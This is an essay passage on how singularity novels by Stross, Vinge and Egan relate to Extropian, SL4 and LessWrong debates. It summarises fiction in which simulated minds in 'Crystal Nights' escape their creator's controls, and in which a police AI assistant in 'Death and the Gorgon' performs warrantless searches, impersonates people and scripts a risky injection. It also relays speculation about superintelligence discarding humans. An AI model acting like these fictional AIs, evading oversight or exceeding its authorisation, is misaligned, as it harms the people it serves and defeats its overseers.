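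None of this can show that the forecast is false, because whether machines will surpass people depends on the machines, not on why anybody hopes or fears that they will. Williams cites a poll from the 1980s in which 39 per cent of Americans agreed that nuclear war was inevitable and that the Rapture would follow, but the missiles were real whatever people believed about them. When Stross traced transhumanism back to Fedorov, replies in the LessWrong thread *[LINK] Charlie Stross* called this guilt by association and brought up Pythagoras, who led a religious sect but whose name is attached to a sound theorem.

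The comparison does affect how much weight to give to believers' confidence. If people would expect a singularity whatever the evidence, the fact that they expect one tells us nothing either way, and we have to look at their arguments. The physicist Michael Nielsen did so a few months before Stross's essay, in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?* He split Vinge's forecast into three steps and gave each a range of probabilities that he thought a reasonable person could hold:

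- Human-level AI arrives within 100 years: 0.1 to 0.9.
- If so, it rapidly and repeatedly improves itself: 0.1 to 0.9.
- If so, the world changes beyond recognition: 0.2 to 0.9.

Multiplying the lowest figures gives 0.2 per cent, and multiplying the highest gives about 73 per cent. Nielsen thought even the low figure was too high to dismiss. A commenter objected that the answer depends on how finely one divides the forecast, since every extra step with its own cautious range reduces the low figure. That is a fair criticism of the ranges, but not of the multiplication. Someone who now considers the first step practically certain because of progress in AI would get between 2 and 81 per cent. This raises the low figure tenfold, but most of the disagreement was always about the other two steps.

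### Preparing for other futures

Like Stross, Vinge wrote singularity fiction but also looked for alternatives to a singularity. *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, his list of his own work, includes his 2007 talk to the Long Now Foundation, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?* Vinge still thought a singularity was the most likely outcome short of a catastrophe, but he described how it might fail to happen. Programmers would never learn to make good use of faster hardware, their largest projects would fail spectacularly, and chip makers would slow down for lack of demand. Humanity might then have a nuclear war, a long golden age, or a cycle of collapses and recoveries. As of late 2026, demand for chips is strong, which is evidence against the slowdown he described.

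The novelist Geoff Ryman and a group of students drew up the Mundane SF manifesto in 2004 as a complaint about science fiction in general. They wanted stories set on or near the Earth that used believable technology, without starships or visiting aliens. Stross told Locus that he understood the complaint to be that writers had become lazy and relied on stock devices that might never exist, among them faster-than-light travel, time travel, alien contact and AI. He said people had mistaken it for a ban on nice toys. AI no longer belongs on that list, and Stross didn't give it up in any case, since he was planning a "mundane SF space opera" about atomic-powered robot mermaids.

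Schroeder objected that the singularity had become too respectable. In *I am the very model of a Singularitarian* (2011), written for Stross's blog that August, he called it the new default future, the one that everybody plans for. He compared it to the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that German tanks went around in 1940. In his alternative, the Rewilding, he reversed the singularity's main assumption, arguing that no amount of intelligence can be the main cause of change. Civilisation advances instead by making artificial systems more like natural ones, which run themselves without direction.

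Schroeder said it wasn't his job to decide whether these ideas were true, because planners need several futures to compare. That is a good reason to write about the Rewilding, but it doesn't make the Rewilding as likely as the future it replaces. Its claim about intelligence can also be tested. Schroeder is wrong if adding more and better artificial researchers makes science and industry move much faster, and at least partly right if experiments, materials and human wishes still limit the pace.

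## Greg Egan's satires of AI projects and rationalists

Greg Egan made much of his case against the singularity in fiction, whereas Stross made his mostly in essays. The story *Crystal Nights* (Egan, 2008), the novel *Zendegi* (2010) and the novella *Death and the Gorgon* (Egan, 2024) mock people who hope that AI or uploading will give them immortality or enormous power. Some of the mockery is about these people's motives, and some is about whether their technology could work. These criticisms need separate answers, because vain or dishonest people can still be right about what a technology can do.

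### Crystal Nights

Daniel Cliff made his first billion from a social network for children under three. He now owns a light-based processor, a small crystal that costs half a billion dollars, and wants to evolve conscious AI on it. His first choice to run the project is the AI researcher Julie Dehghani. She objects that evolution works through failure and death, and that nobody deliberately inflicted the suffering that produced humans. Cliff says that if he doesn't do it, someone worse will, and she asks how his project would stop that person. He also plans to breed the creatures for gratitude, but she suspects that he can't have minds that are both superhuman and eager to please him.

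Cliff hires Lucien Crace instead, who made his name with a website that found scientific excuses for overeating. They fill a simulated world called Sapphire with crablike creatures, the Phites, and select them like this:

1. The Phites' bodies consist of visible beads that they can rearrange, so they can copy each other's anatomy. One species cuts open a live rival to learn how it breathes thin air.
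2. Cliff keeps these two inventive species, and Crace erases ten million other Phites in an instant.
3. The survivors become about as clever as chimpanzees but have no language. Crace blights their crops and offers new food that is hard to get without planning and communication. Hundreds of millions of tribes starve. Cliff considers making starvation quicker, but Crace says this would cut short a period of "intense motivation".
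4. Eventually the Phites talk. Cliff finds the word "grief" in an index of their conversations and makes them immortal. He also stops them having children, because the crystals have no room.
5. From then on he selects ideas instead of bodies. Software called the Thought Police spreads mathematics and suppresses poems of mourning for the old life.

Until the fourth step, Cliff tells himself that the Phites' suffering is shallow. He changes his mind only when they can describe it, so his method guarantees that he gets the evidence after the famines. Egan, who came to regret the Autoverse in *Permutation City* for similar reasons, gives him no good excuse. Cliff reveals himself to a Phite he calls Primo, who asks why he didn't stop time in Sapphire until he had a bigger computer. Cliff answers that he is mortal and that a war is coming in his own world. But he has already frozen Sapphire for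 eighteen months to write software and for another six months to study the Phites' language. The Phites wouldn't have noticed a longer wait, and the main risk was that Cliff would die before he became a god.

He loses control in stages. The Phites redesign their brains and adopt a language that his software can't translate. He encourages about a quarter of them to refuse the change, so that the rest will keep explaining things in the old language, and makes Primo his informant. Then he gives the Phites remote control of a tiny laboratory in his basement, hoping they will build better computers and upload him. They think millions of times faster than people. Even at one million times human speed, the ten seconds it takes to shout a warning would feel like nearly four months to them.

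Within a day the Phites overtake human physics. The Thought Police would have stopped them from uploading themselves through the data link, so they create a separate pocket universe and pull the crystals and the laboratory into it. Cliff survives with severe burns. A reviewer quoted in Vector's *BSFA nominee* (2009) compares him to Frankenstein and cheers the Phites for finding "a third way", in which they neither serve their creator nor bother to take revenge. Crace resigns, explaining that he never believed in a war of the gods and worked for the money. In his hospital bed, Cliff begins planning his own universe and decides he will need workers.

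Egan's main argument is moral, that nobody has the right to make minds by this method. He doesn't suggest that the technology can't work, since the experiment succeeds far too well. He also shows that an overseer can block only the escape routes he has thought of, a standard worry in AI safety. Both characters were poor at predicting how AI would be developed. Dehghani says that speed alone leads nowhere because AI is "a maze, not a highway", and Cliff says that his method is the only way she will see AI in her lifetime. Developers have since made general-purpose AI by training networks on vast amounts of human writing, which required much faster computers but not the famines used in the story.

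### Zendegi

*Zendegi* is set largely in a near-future Iran. One of its minor targets is the Benign Superintelligence Bootstrap Project, which wants to set off Good's intelligence explosion and expects "a being of truly God-like powers" to emerge within weeks or perhaps hours. A billionaire donates his fortune to the Project in the hope of living forever, but he dies. The Project spends five billion dollars on "padded salaries and empty verbiage".

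Another satirical character is Nate Caplan, who introduces himself to the scientist Nasim by saying his IQ is 160. He offers her half a million dollars to make him the first person she uploads, and says she can reach him through his blog, Overpowering Falsehood. A LessWrong post, *Greg Egan disses stand-ins for Overcoming Bias, SIAI in new book*, identifies Egan's targets as the Singularity Institute (SIAI), where Yudkowsky worked, and Overcoming Bias, the blog he and Robin Hanson had set up.

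This mockery includes an argument about money. Donors can't check progress towards a machine that is expected to be useless until it can suddenly do everything, so the Project can spend any amount without visibly failing. The post's author isn't sure whether Egan means its staff to be frauds or to have fooled themselves. Either way, the criticism gives donors a reason not to fund the organisation, but it doesn't show that nobody else could build a machine that improves itself.

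The main plot deals with a more modest technology. Martin, a widower in Tehran, is dying of cancer and wants a copy of himself to help bring up his young son, Javeed. Nasim can't scan a whole brain, so she adjusts a general model of the brain until it responds as Martin does. The copy is supposed to keep Javeed company in a virtual-reality game. It needs Martin's values and manner, but it isn't meant to be a complete person who would understand what he had lost. Martin tests it by playing the part of his son. When he provokes it, the copy flies into a rage that Martin would have controlled, and he gives up the plan.

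The copy has Martin's strong feelings without enough of whatever kept them in check. Nobody could safely leave a child with it, and if it feels anything, its own position is wretched. The novel's moral is that anyone who makes something human should make it whole. This is partly a technical claim, that people can't cut out the useful parts of a mind and expect them to behave well. It leaves open the possibility that complete copies, such as the citizens of *Diaspora*, would do very well.

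The review quoted in the LessWrong post says that Egan's opponents always end up as "puppets or strawmen", and that he is too nice to be nasty and not accurate enough as a mimic. The reviewer also finds the satire ironic, since Yudkowsky had called Egan's *Permutation City* the best science fiction book ever written. One LessWrong reader made the better objection that *Zendegi* warns that brain-like AI is morally dangerous and could go horribly wrong, yet ridicules people who were organising because they already thought so. The same reader thought Caplan, a ruthless millionaire who never procrastinates, had little in common with the forum's members. Another reader wrote a mock film trailer in which Egan can't defend his denial of higher kinds of intelligence and resorts to derision.

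Hanson's readers discussed Egan on Overcoming Bias. Some complained that fiction nearly always treats the wish to become more than human as a fault. Others argued about whether wealth should decide who gets to transcend human limits, as it would if Nasim took Caplan's money. One pointed out that giving every descendant an equal share would also cause trouble, since someone who created 4,000 descendants would claim two thousand times as much for them as someone who created two.

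The satirical scenes were better received in *Greg Egan's 2010 novel, Zendegi, has a few scenes satirizing rationalists*, a thread on a forum hostile to the rationalist movement. One commenter, who first learned of the novel from the scenes quoted there, wrote that the satire captured their own thoughts about AI better than they could have.

### Death and the Gorgon

An old mine in Colorado collapses, killing a security guard and thawing the frozen heads of 107 people who had hoped to be resurrected. The sheriff, Beth Andersen, discovers that some of them won their places in a lottery run by a charity called Optimized Giving, or OG. The lottery is a front for selling contract killings. OG recruits terminally ill believers to carry out the killings and pays them with cryonic storage. Gangsters who had lost people to these killers brought down the mine so that none of the killers would reach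 paradise.

OG resembles the part of effective altruism called longtermism, which gives great weight to the distant future. Effective altruists try to do the most good with a given amount of money. According to a professor who studies people who have left OG, its members expect up to 10⁵⁶ future people and regard any delay in colonising space as mass murder. OG's recruiter tells a supposed assassin that shooting a stranger will make the future bigger "by a fraction". The arithmetic behind such a remark might go like this:

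- Suppose an action makes a future population of 10⁵⁶ larger by one part in 10³⁰.
- It adds 10²⁶ lives, which is about a million billion times the number of people who have ever lived.
- One murder is negligible by comparison.

The multiplication is correct, but nobody can know that the action has this effect. It could just as easily make the future smaller by one part in 10³⁰, and by the same calculation the murder would then be an unimaginable catastrophe. Beth compares OG to a child who thinks she can break the speed of light by whirling a rope a million miles long. Physics forbids it, but the child should have realised she couldn't control the rope even before learning that. This is the novella's best argument, and it doesn't depend on whether space colonies or superintelligence are possible.

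Egan's objection to cryonics, by contrast, is about what technology can do. The company's technical chief says that future algorithms will fill in whatever the damaged brains have lost. Beth's husband replies that no autocorrect can turn a few keystrokes into a million-word autobiography. The algorithm would have to invent the rest, and the result would be a new person with some of the customer's habits. If freezing destroys the information, no amount of waiting will bring it back. Beth compares the thawed brains to liver pâté, but it would take experiments to find out how much information survives.

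Beth's deputy, Ken Osgood, treats the department's AI assistant, Sherlock, as a friend. Sherlock writes him a rap about how they would take a bullet for each other. Sherlock also finds the professor and works out the real name of one of OG's recruits from public posts, which the police aren't supposed to do without a warrant. It then imitates three former believers online so well that OG considers two of them for the lottery.

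Ken poses as one of them in person, with Sherlock feeding him lines through an implant. OG's recruiter hands him a syringe and says it contains drug-resistant hepatitis. Sherlock predicts that the character would take the injection, and Ken does. The syringe holds only salt water. Ken says he knew it was a bluff, but the log shows he repeated most of the script word for word.

Ken asked Sherlock to work out what a dying fanatic would do, and it did. He wrongly assumed that it was also looking after him. His case is still a good warning about any assistant that plays a role convincingly. Beth goes further and insists that Sherlock has no idea what its words mean. That is harder to prove from one bad instruction, because a human scriptwriter absorbed in a character could have made the same mistake.

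### Motives or machines

*Comment on "Death and the Gorgon"*, a LessWrong review, is by a member of the community who is also angry with that community. The reviewer accepts much of the portrait. Effective altruists mostly don't count climate change as a threat to humanity's existence, and the talk of murdering future people is an uncharitable summary of a real paper by Nick Bostrom. The professor in the novella leaves out Bostrom's conclusion that ensuring humanity's survival matters more than spreading quickly. The assassinations are invented, but effective altruist organisations did take money from Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange turned out to be a huge fraud. Most of those organisations didn't know about the fraud, and presumably most of OG's members didn't know about the assassinations.

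The reviewer complains that Egan too often dismisses ideas without answering them. The narrator calls superintelligent AI and simulated universes "stale clichés from fifty-year-old science fiction". As the reviewer says, an idea isn't false because novelists have used it or because peer pressure helped to spread it. In the comments, another reader defended Egan by extending the rope comparison to the other ideas. On this reading, Egan thinks they are useless as a guide to action, whether or not they are true. That defense works for rival aliens in distant galaxies, but much less well for AI, which people are building now and can decide how to build.

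The novella ends with Beth mocking the "fools who believe that they’re going to be omnipotent". The reviewer found this odd from the author of *Diaspora*, in which the software citizens could have wiped out the fleshers. Egan's story "Crystal Nights" is an even better reply, since the minds its creator thought he controlled ruin him financially and nearly kill him.

### Egan on transhumanists and chatbots

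Egan has been just as blunt outside his fiction. In a comment posted under his name on Russell Blackford's blog in 2008, he granted that a handful of transhumanists thought rationally about the future, but likened most of the others to a religious cargo cult that expects self-modifying AI to have magical powers. According to a LessWrong commenter, though, he has said that human nature won't last forever and that he expects conscious AI in his lifetime. He therefore seems to disagree with transhumanists less about what may eventually be possible than about sudden, unlimited self-improvement and the attitudes of people waiting for it.

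When someone on Twitter found it funny that LessWrong readers like his books, Egan replied that some of those readers still prefer the "early, funny ones" that predate "the cult". *An angry review of Greg Egan's Didicosm*, another LessWrong post, offers a kinder guess, that Egan now avoids stories of transcendence because he fears devoted readers will take them literally and damage their lives.

His record on current AI is weaker. Google once illustrated the novelist's biography with a photograph of an engineering professor also called Greg Egan. Egan wrote on his website that this showed how laughable it was to think Google's "relentlessly over-hyped" AI would ever make sense of information on the web. Google's models now do that routinely, although they still make mistakes. In September 2025, Egan was using *Greg Egan's Home Page* to ask people not to send him "slabs of text disgorged by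 chatbots" for comment.

Egan may have had correspondents like one reader who commented on the LessWrong review. This reader had once fed ChatGPT all of "Orphanogenesis", the chapter in which Yatima becomes self-aware, to help it understand itself, and believed that this had worked. The reviewer replied that this was exactly the kind of thing Egan was reacting to.

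## What passed between the novelists and the Extropians, SL4 and LessWrong

The narrator of Egan's "Death and the Gorgon" dismisses superintelligence and simulated universes as old science fiction. Stross made a similar criticism of Silicon Valley billionaires in a 2023 talk. The blog post *…ever wonder why the 21st century feels like we're living* quotes him as saying that their ideology comes "straight out of an uncritical reading of the bad science fiction of decades past". If he is right, people who argued about the singularity took their arguments from novelists. A milder view is that the novels drew readers to the subject and gave them words for it, but the arguments came from elsewhere.

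### What would count as influence

Several kinds of evidence can connect a novel with a community, and some are much stronger than others.

- A reader may report that a particular book changed their mind. This is the most direct evidence, although people tend to tidy up the story of their own conversion.
- A citation shows that a writer knew a book, but the writer may have held the same view before reading it.
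- A borrowed term must have come from somewhere, though perhaps at third hand.
- An acknowledgement shows who helped an author, but rarely how.
- Membership of the same mailing list shows only that two people had the opportunity to influence each other.

Resemblance alone is even weaker evidence, because the novelists and their readers had often read the same nonfiction, such as Good's paper, Moravec's *Mind Children*, and *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler's book about machines that build things atom by atom. Stross gave an example in *Charlie Stross, Singularity Sky* (Lebkowsky, 2003), a public interview on the WELL. He thought that Bruce Sterling's novel *Schismatrix*, from the mid-1980s, still read like cutting-edge science fiction, except that the word "nanotechnology" never appears. Drexler's book hadn't come out yet. Nanomachines could later turn up both in novels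 and on mailing lists without either side copying the other.

Good's paper is a less clear-cut common source, because Good evidently thought that fiction had made the point before him. He ended the passage on the intelligence explosion by remarking that it was curious how seldom the point was made outside science fiction, and that it is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously.

### The Extropians read Vinge and Egan

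After Vernor Vinge died in 2024, the philosopher Max More, a founder of the Extropian movement, wrote in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* that he had read *True Names* in 1987, *Marooned in Realtime* in May 1989 and *A Fire Upon the Deep* in February 1993. He read the first two before the Extropians' list started, early enough for them to affect the movement. But More doesn't report that any of the three changed his mind. He enjoyed the libertarian background of some of Vinge's stories and admired the Zones of Thought as a clever way around a writer's problem, so he sounds more like a reader who found a congenial author than one who was persuaded.

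The Extropians also treated Vinge as an expert on the real future. More and his wife, the artist Natasha Vita-More, met him in San Diego in 1997, and she published an interview. Asked about art after the singularity, Vinge said he thought early posthumans would find everything new again, because Homer and Shakespeare had never attempted anything that required more than human ability. He also suggested that the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no bigger than a human's, with everything else happening unconsciously. Watts built *Blindsight* on a related idea nine years later, but he took much of his material from Metzinger, and the resemblance alone doesn't show a connection to Vinge.

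Members of the list also argued about Egan. In April 2000 Paul Hughes wrote that he had just read *Permutation City* and loved it, and asked what others thought of the dust theory. Geoff Smith replied that he hoped for a disproof, and argued that the theory was unlikely because his own world was too orderly.

Egan gave the same objection in the answers he posted in 2007 and called it the strongest. He says he wrote the novel's ending, published in 1994, to dramatise this suspicion, so the later date of his answers doesn't show that the Extropians influenced him. Smith may have taken the objection from the book or worked it out himself.

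### Matrioshka brains

One well-documented borrowing went from the Extropians to a novelist. In July 1999 a member of the Extropians' list wanted ways to help people visualise transhumanist ideas, including the Jupiter brain, a computer as big as a planet. Robert Bradbury replied in *M-Brains trump J-Brains* (Bradbury, 1999) that Jupiter brains were obsolete, because a computer of that size would melt if it used all the power of a star, and it would waste most of its energy pumping coolant through itself.

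Bradbury proposed nested shells around the star instead, each made of whatever kind of computronium worked best at its temperature. He estimated that one shell could use about 30 per cent of the star's energy and that several, by reusing waste heat, might use 80 or 90 per cent. The whole structure would have at least a thousand trillion times the thinking capacity of all humanity. He thought the idea needed a cool name, since black holes had benefited greatly from theirs, and called it a Matrioshka brain, after the Russian nesting dolls.

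Five years later, in *A minor point on the history of Matrioshka Brains* (Bradbury, 2004), he traced the idea to the physicists Freeman Dyson and Richard Feynman, to Drexler, and to his own training in microbiology, where one organism often lives off what another produces. Dyson had suggested in 1960 that an advanced civilisation might surround its star with a swarm of orbiting objects, which many people, including the makers of *Star Trek*, wrongly took for a solid sphere. The Jupiter brain came from the Extropians' private list, probably from a member named Perry Metzger. Bradbury didn't name a novel among his sources.

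Stross used the name and the design in the first chapter of *Accelerando*. Posting as cstross, he said he wrote that chapter in 1998, a year before Bradbury announced the name. Stross presumably added the name in a later draft, since the story didn't appear in print until June 2001.

Another idea in *Accelerando* may have come from the list. In December 1999, during a discussion of extraterrestrial civilisations, a member asked whether a Matrioshka brain would think more slowly as it grew, because signals would take longer to cross it. Bradbury agreed that getting larger had diminishing returns. Stross later used the same delay to explain why advanced aliens stay at home, though he could have worked it out independently, since it follows from the speed of light.

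According to the encyclopedia article *Robert J. Bradbury*, Nick Bostrom also cited Bradbury's notes in his 2003 paper on the simulation argument, as the source for an estimate that a computer with the mass of a large planet could perform 10⁴² operations a second. Stross and Bostrom both drew on Bradbury, so the enormous computers in their work are not evidence that one influenced the other.

Sometimes a single message borrowed an idea from fiction and suggested a new one for it. *TECH*, a post to the list from June 1999, took the phrase "computational origami" from the novelist David Zindell and used it to describe how Jupiter brains might be folded into pockets that are larger inside than outside, like the time machine in *Doctor Who*. The post then recommended the idea for its "science-fiction potential".

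### SL4 and the sentence on page 47

SL4's founder, Yudkowsky, was a reader of Vinge. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (Yudkowsky, 1998), which he posted to the Extropians' list when he was eighteen, he recalled borrowing *True Names and Other Dangers*, a collection of Vinge's stories, from a library. On page 47, Vinge says that history will reach "a kind of singularity", where extrapolation breaks down. Yudkowsky first thought that Vinge was right, and then that he had found his life's work. His essay "Staring Into the Singularity" followed a few months later.

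This is very strong testimony, but the sentence comes from one of Vinge's notes on his stories, not from a story. *Go read some Vernor Vinge* points out that *True Names* itself portrays AIs as relentlessly self-improving machines, but Yudkowsky doesn't mention them in the post. A plain statement of Vinge's opinion convinced him. Fiction had already given him a different dream, of walking as an upload through his favourite science fiction and fantasy worlds and building a planet of his own. That dream also came from a nonfiction book he grew up with, *Great Mambo Chicken and the Transhuman Condition*, Ed Regis's account of scientists with extravagant ideas about the future.

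In the post, Yudkowsky also calls superintelligences "the Powers", a term from Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep*. He had once been sure that the Powers would be ethical and would therefore upgrade him into one of them. By 1998 he still expected them to be ethical, but no longer thought this ruled out "taking us apart for spare atoms". He thought simple efficiency might require it, even if people posed no threat to the Powers.

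In Vinge's novel, most Powers ignore lesser minds, which usually keeps those minds safe. Yudkowsky had borrowed the word "Power" but concluded nearly the opposite, that a Power's indifference could be fatal. He repeated the point to Horgan in 2016, in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, where he described a fatal AI that neither loves nor hates people but can use their atoms for something else. In 1998 he had drawn no practical warning from it. He asked then whether it would be so horrible if humanity died giving birth to something greater, and his commitment to bringing about the singularity hardly depended on the odds of anybody surviving it.

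SL4 took its name from a scale Yudkowsky devised in 1999 to rank how radical a future a person can contemplate without alarm. SL stands for "shock level", after Alvin Toffler's book *Future Shock* (1970).

| Level | What people at this level accept calmly | Who they are |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everyday technology | Most people |
| 1 | Virtual reality, living to a hundred | Programmers and early adopters |
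| 2 | Medical immortality, exploring the planets, major genetic engineering | The average science fiction fan |
| 3 | Nanotechnology, human-level AI, uploading | Extropians and other transhumanists |
| 4 | The singularity, Jupiter brains, Powers | Singularitarians |

The scale places the average science fiction fan two levels below the list's intended members, so Yudkowsky evidently thought most of the genre too tame. The top level's vocabulary includes "Jupiter brains", which came from the Extropians' list, and "Powers", which came from a novel.

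Yudkowsky meant the scale for people who want to explain the future to others. People can usually cope with ideas one level above their own, but ideas two or three levels up are likely to frighten them. *Yudkowsky's Scale of Future Shock Levels*, a notice from Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, recommended the scale as a "key tool of memetic engineering" and observed that lower levels look boring to a reader and higher ones look flaky. Novels can move people up the scale, since a reader who has read four hundred pages about Egan's Copies will not find uploading shocking. But the scale measures only what people are used to, which does not affect what will happen.

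### Table legs and the meaning of fun

Yudkowsky took vocabulary from fiction and, more substantially, a problem about immortality. In *Permutation City*, Peer happily turns table legs on a lathe. If an immortal mind can hope for nothing better, living forever looks much less attractive.

Yudkowsky's *Singularity Fun Theory* lists several worries common among transhumanists. One, taken from Egan, is whether immortals would have to remove their own capacity for boredom, so that they could spend a thousand years carving table legs. Others are whether the highest form of existence is simply to stimulate one's own pleasure centre, and whether people without real problems would need artificial danger. Yudkowsky wanted to describe at least one activity that people would recognise as fun and that avoided all of these outcomes, without trying to define fun completely.

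He returned to the table legs in "Complex Novelty", a December 2008 essay. He argued that an activity stays interesting while it has something new to teach, and that a mind that has used up the activities at its own level can grow. People can enjoy far more kinds of game than chimpanzees can, and a larger mind should be able to enjoy still more. It is hard to say whether the supply grows fast enough to last forever, since nobody has a way to count kinds of fun. Yudkowsky was replying directly to a scene in a novel, and might have framed the problem quite differently without it.

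### The warning about fictional evidence

By then Yudkowsky had warned others against reasoning from novels. According to *Generalization From Fictional Evidence* (Nesov, Ravid and steven0461), he coined that phrase in a 2003 talk. He developed the idea in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (Yudkowsky, 2007), an Overcoming Bias essay that later became part of LessWrong's core reading. He complained that more than half the time, people brought up *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots when he first mentioned advanced AI.

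His first objection is that a good story and a good forecast have different requirements. He quoted Bostrom's remark that nobody makes films in which humanity suddenly goes extinct without warning. Such an extinction might be more probable than a war that human heroes win, but it wouldn't be much fun to watch.

Correcting for that bias isn't enough, because a story can't express uncertainty. Yudkowsky illustrated this with a parody in which the hero carries a weapon into an alien spacecraft, and the weapon is a titanium sword with 30 per cent probability, a crowbar with 20 per cent and a black discus with 45 per cent. A novelist has to choose one, and do the same for thousands of other details. If a story depends on twenty independent details, each 90 per cent likely, the chance that all of them are right is about 12 per cent (0.9²⁰). Yet extra detail can make a story feel more likely. Yudkowsky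 told Horgan about professional forecasters who, in 1982, rated the combination of a Soviet invasion of Poland and a break in diplomatic relations as more probable than a break in relations alone.

The essay's most original argument is about how people come to consider a possibility at all. Yudkowsky supposed that it takes 100 bits of information to specify a scenario as detailed as *The Matrix*, which makes it one of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possibilities. Each bit of evidence halves the remaining possibilities. After 98 bits only four remain, and it becomes reasonable to ask about *The Matrix* by name. Anybody who starts by asking "Will it be like *The Matrix*?" has skipped nearly all of the evidence needed to single out that scenario. People can make this mistake without believing the film. They treat it as a historical case, as if somebody had already built an AI on another planet and it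 had ended badly.

Yudkowsky admitted to making the mistake himself. Somebody had argued that Vinge must expect little from links between brains and computers, because Tunç Blumenthal, the most advanced of the time travellers in *Marooned in Realtime*, isn't very powerful. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that Tunç had lost most of his hardware, then questioned his own reply, since Tunç never existed and couldn't have lost anything. Tunç's limited power shows only that Vinge chose to write him that way, perhaps for reasons unrelated to forecasting. A novel can still be weak evidence of what a well-informed author expects.

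### Whether anyone listened

More than a hundred later posts and comments link to the essay, the latest from 2024, so people on LessWrong knew the rule. They also applied it to the essay's author, Yudkowsky. When he wrote an argument about AI safety as a dialogue between fictional characters, a reader complained that the plot had settled the question in favour of one side, and accused him of generalising from fictional evidence.

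But he and other LessWrong writers kept drawing on novels. Within weeks of the warning he published "Thou Art Godshatter", named after the godshatter in Pham's head in *A Fire Upon the Deep*. The essay explains how natural selection, which favors only reproduction, left people with many separate desires, such as love, curiosity and a taste for sugar. It doesn't break the rule, because its evidence comes from biology and it takes only an image from Vinge.

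In "Amputation of Destiny" (December 2008), Yudkowsky used Banks's Culture to argue that people would lose something important if they lived among Minds that surpassed them at everything. He took this as a reason not to make the first superintelligence a person. He was using the Culture to work out what he would want, not to predict the future, and an imaginary society may serve that purpose as well as a real one. The risk is that a reader responds to the author's skill, since Banks could have made the same society look delightful or unbearable by choosing a different hero.

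Discussions of the dust theory on LessWrong were mostly free of the fallacy. One member was still haunted by the idea more than a year after reading *Permutation City*. Readers replied by bringing up Tegmark's mathematical universes and a similar puzzle in physics about minds that form briefly by chance. None of them argued from what happens to Durham. One reader who didn't know the book had to ask for a summary, which suggests that people were already discussing the problem separately from the story. A contributor to a forum for effective altruists found that the dust theory made them trust Bostrom's simulation argument less, because it left them unsure what it means to simulate somebody.

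*Accelerando as a "Slow, Reasonably Nice Takeoff" Story* comes closer to what Yudkowsky warned about. It notes that many people who expect a slow takeoff picture only the early, comprehensible part, and offers the novel to help them imagine the rest. That is a sensible use of fiction, and it goes against Yudkowsky's claim that other people's imaginations stop readers from using their own. But Stross replied with a much bleaker reading of the ending. His reply didn't make humanity's real prospects any worse, so nobody should have drawn comfort from the novel's survivors in the first place.

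Critics outside the community suspected less respectable motives for the warning. In the blog post *From Future Shock to Future Fatigue* (Carrico, 2008), Dale Carrico quoted a reader, Jim Fehlinger, who said that singularitarians had taken the opposite position ten years earlier. Fehlinger suspected sour grapes, because the leading science fiction writers hadn't taken the futurists as seriously as the futurists expected. Carrico added that futurists were competing with novelists for the same readers, and that their scenarios were often just science fiction without the characters or plot. A commenter who seems to be Yudkowsky replied that the essay already dealt with the usual defences of fiction as an aid to visualisation.

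Fehlinger was right that the tone had changed. In 1998 Yudkowsky quoted Vinge almost as scripture, and by 2007 he was correcting himself for arguing from one of Vinge's characters. But sour grapes is a less convincing explanation, because he kept reading and citing novelists and wrote a good deal of fiction himself. He told Horgan that nonfiction conveys knowledge while fiction conveys experience, so a story can let readers feel what it is like to use a method of reasoning that an essay could only explain.

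People who build AI still write singularity stories for similar reasons. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published a lecture on coming to terms with AI's success, together with a short story meant to work out what a good singularity might look like (Clark 2026, *Import AI 458*).

### What the novelists took back

In 2003, Stross called himself a "fellow-traveller" of the Extropians. He did not object to their goals but found some of their methods dubious. He told Lebkowsky and the other participants that he had first met Ken MacLeod through the Extropians' mailing list, so at least two of the novelists who satirised runaway uploads knew the Extropians first-hand. This may be why the satire is so specific. In *Accelerando*, the investor who hires the lobsters is "a specialist in extropian investment fields", and Manfred has known him for years through a closed mailing list. R.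 U. Sirius, a writer on cyberculture, told Stross he had particularly enjoyed the parody of the Extropians in *Singularity Sky* (2003), but wondered how many readers would get it.

Twenty years after *Accelerando* came out, Stross told the news agency AFP that the list had been one of his inspirations, and remembered "some interesting and very odd people" on it. He also said that the futurist Ray Kurzweil had "strip-mined" its conversations for his own books. Stross had said in 2003 that he took *Accelerando*'s running measure of the solar system's computing power from one of those books. If his account of Kurzweil is fair, some of what he borrowed may have come from a list he had read himself.

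The novelists also read each other's work. Stross thanked MacLeod, Cory Doctorow, Hannu Rajaniemi and Damien Broderick, among others, for commenting on early drafts of *Accelerando*. Broderick, an Australian novelist, had also written *The Spike*, a nonfiction book about the singularity. Rajaniemi therefore knew Stross's treatment of uploads years before he published *The Quantum Thief*, though the acknowledgement doesn't show whether he borrowed from it or contributed to it.

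### Did the novels shape the arguments?

The argument for an intelligence explosion drew very little from the novels. Yudkowsky credited it to Good when he spoke to Horgan, and said that the outcome depends on whether each self-improvement lets an AI find a larger one. In 1998 he had offered *Singularity Analysis* as a set of guesses about life after "Vernor Vinge's Singularity". By 2016 he had stopped using the word "Singularity" because it had acquired too many incompatible meanings, but the argument did not depend on the word.

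Novels had more influence on ideas about what would make a posthuman life worth living than on large engineering ideas. People objected to the particular futures shown in Peer's lathe and Banks's idle citizens, and developed their objections into theories, so fiction contributed more than vocabulary. For large engineering ideas such as the Matrioshka brain, fiction did not contribute even the vocabulary, since Stross got both the word and the design from the Extropians.

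Recruitment is harder to measure, because people whom Vinge inspired have written about it, while readers he didn't inspire have had no reason to. Even one recruit can matter a great deal, as Yudkowsky did by helping to found both the Singularity Institute and LessWrong. But he might well have found the same idea in Vinge's 1993 essay, which was freely available online.

Stross's charge that the ideology came straight from old science fiction is therefore too simple, and he has other explanations himself. He told AFP that it is what you get when bright, technically minded former Christians reinvent religion. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru and the historian Émile Torres grouped transhumanism, Extropianism, rationalism and several related movements under the acronym TESCREAL and traced them all to Anglo-American eugenics. These accounts may all be partly true, but the more sources the movement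 has, the less of it each one explains. Stross is also using the movement as material for his own work. In one of his current projects, humanity's distant descendants have religions based on TESCREAL and fight holy wars over who will set the rules in an upload heaven that nobody has built.

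## How fast self-improvement runs in the novels and in measured AI progress

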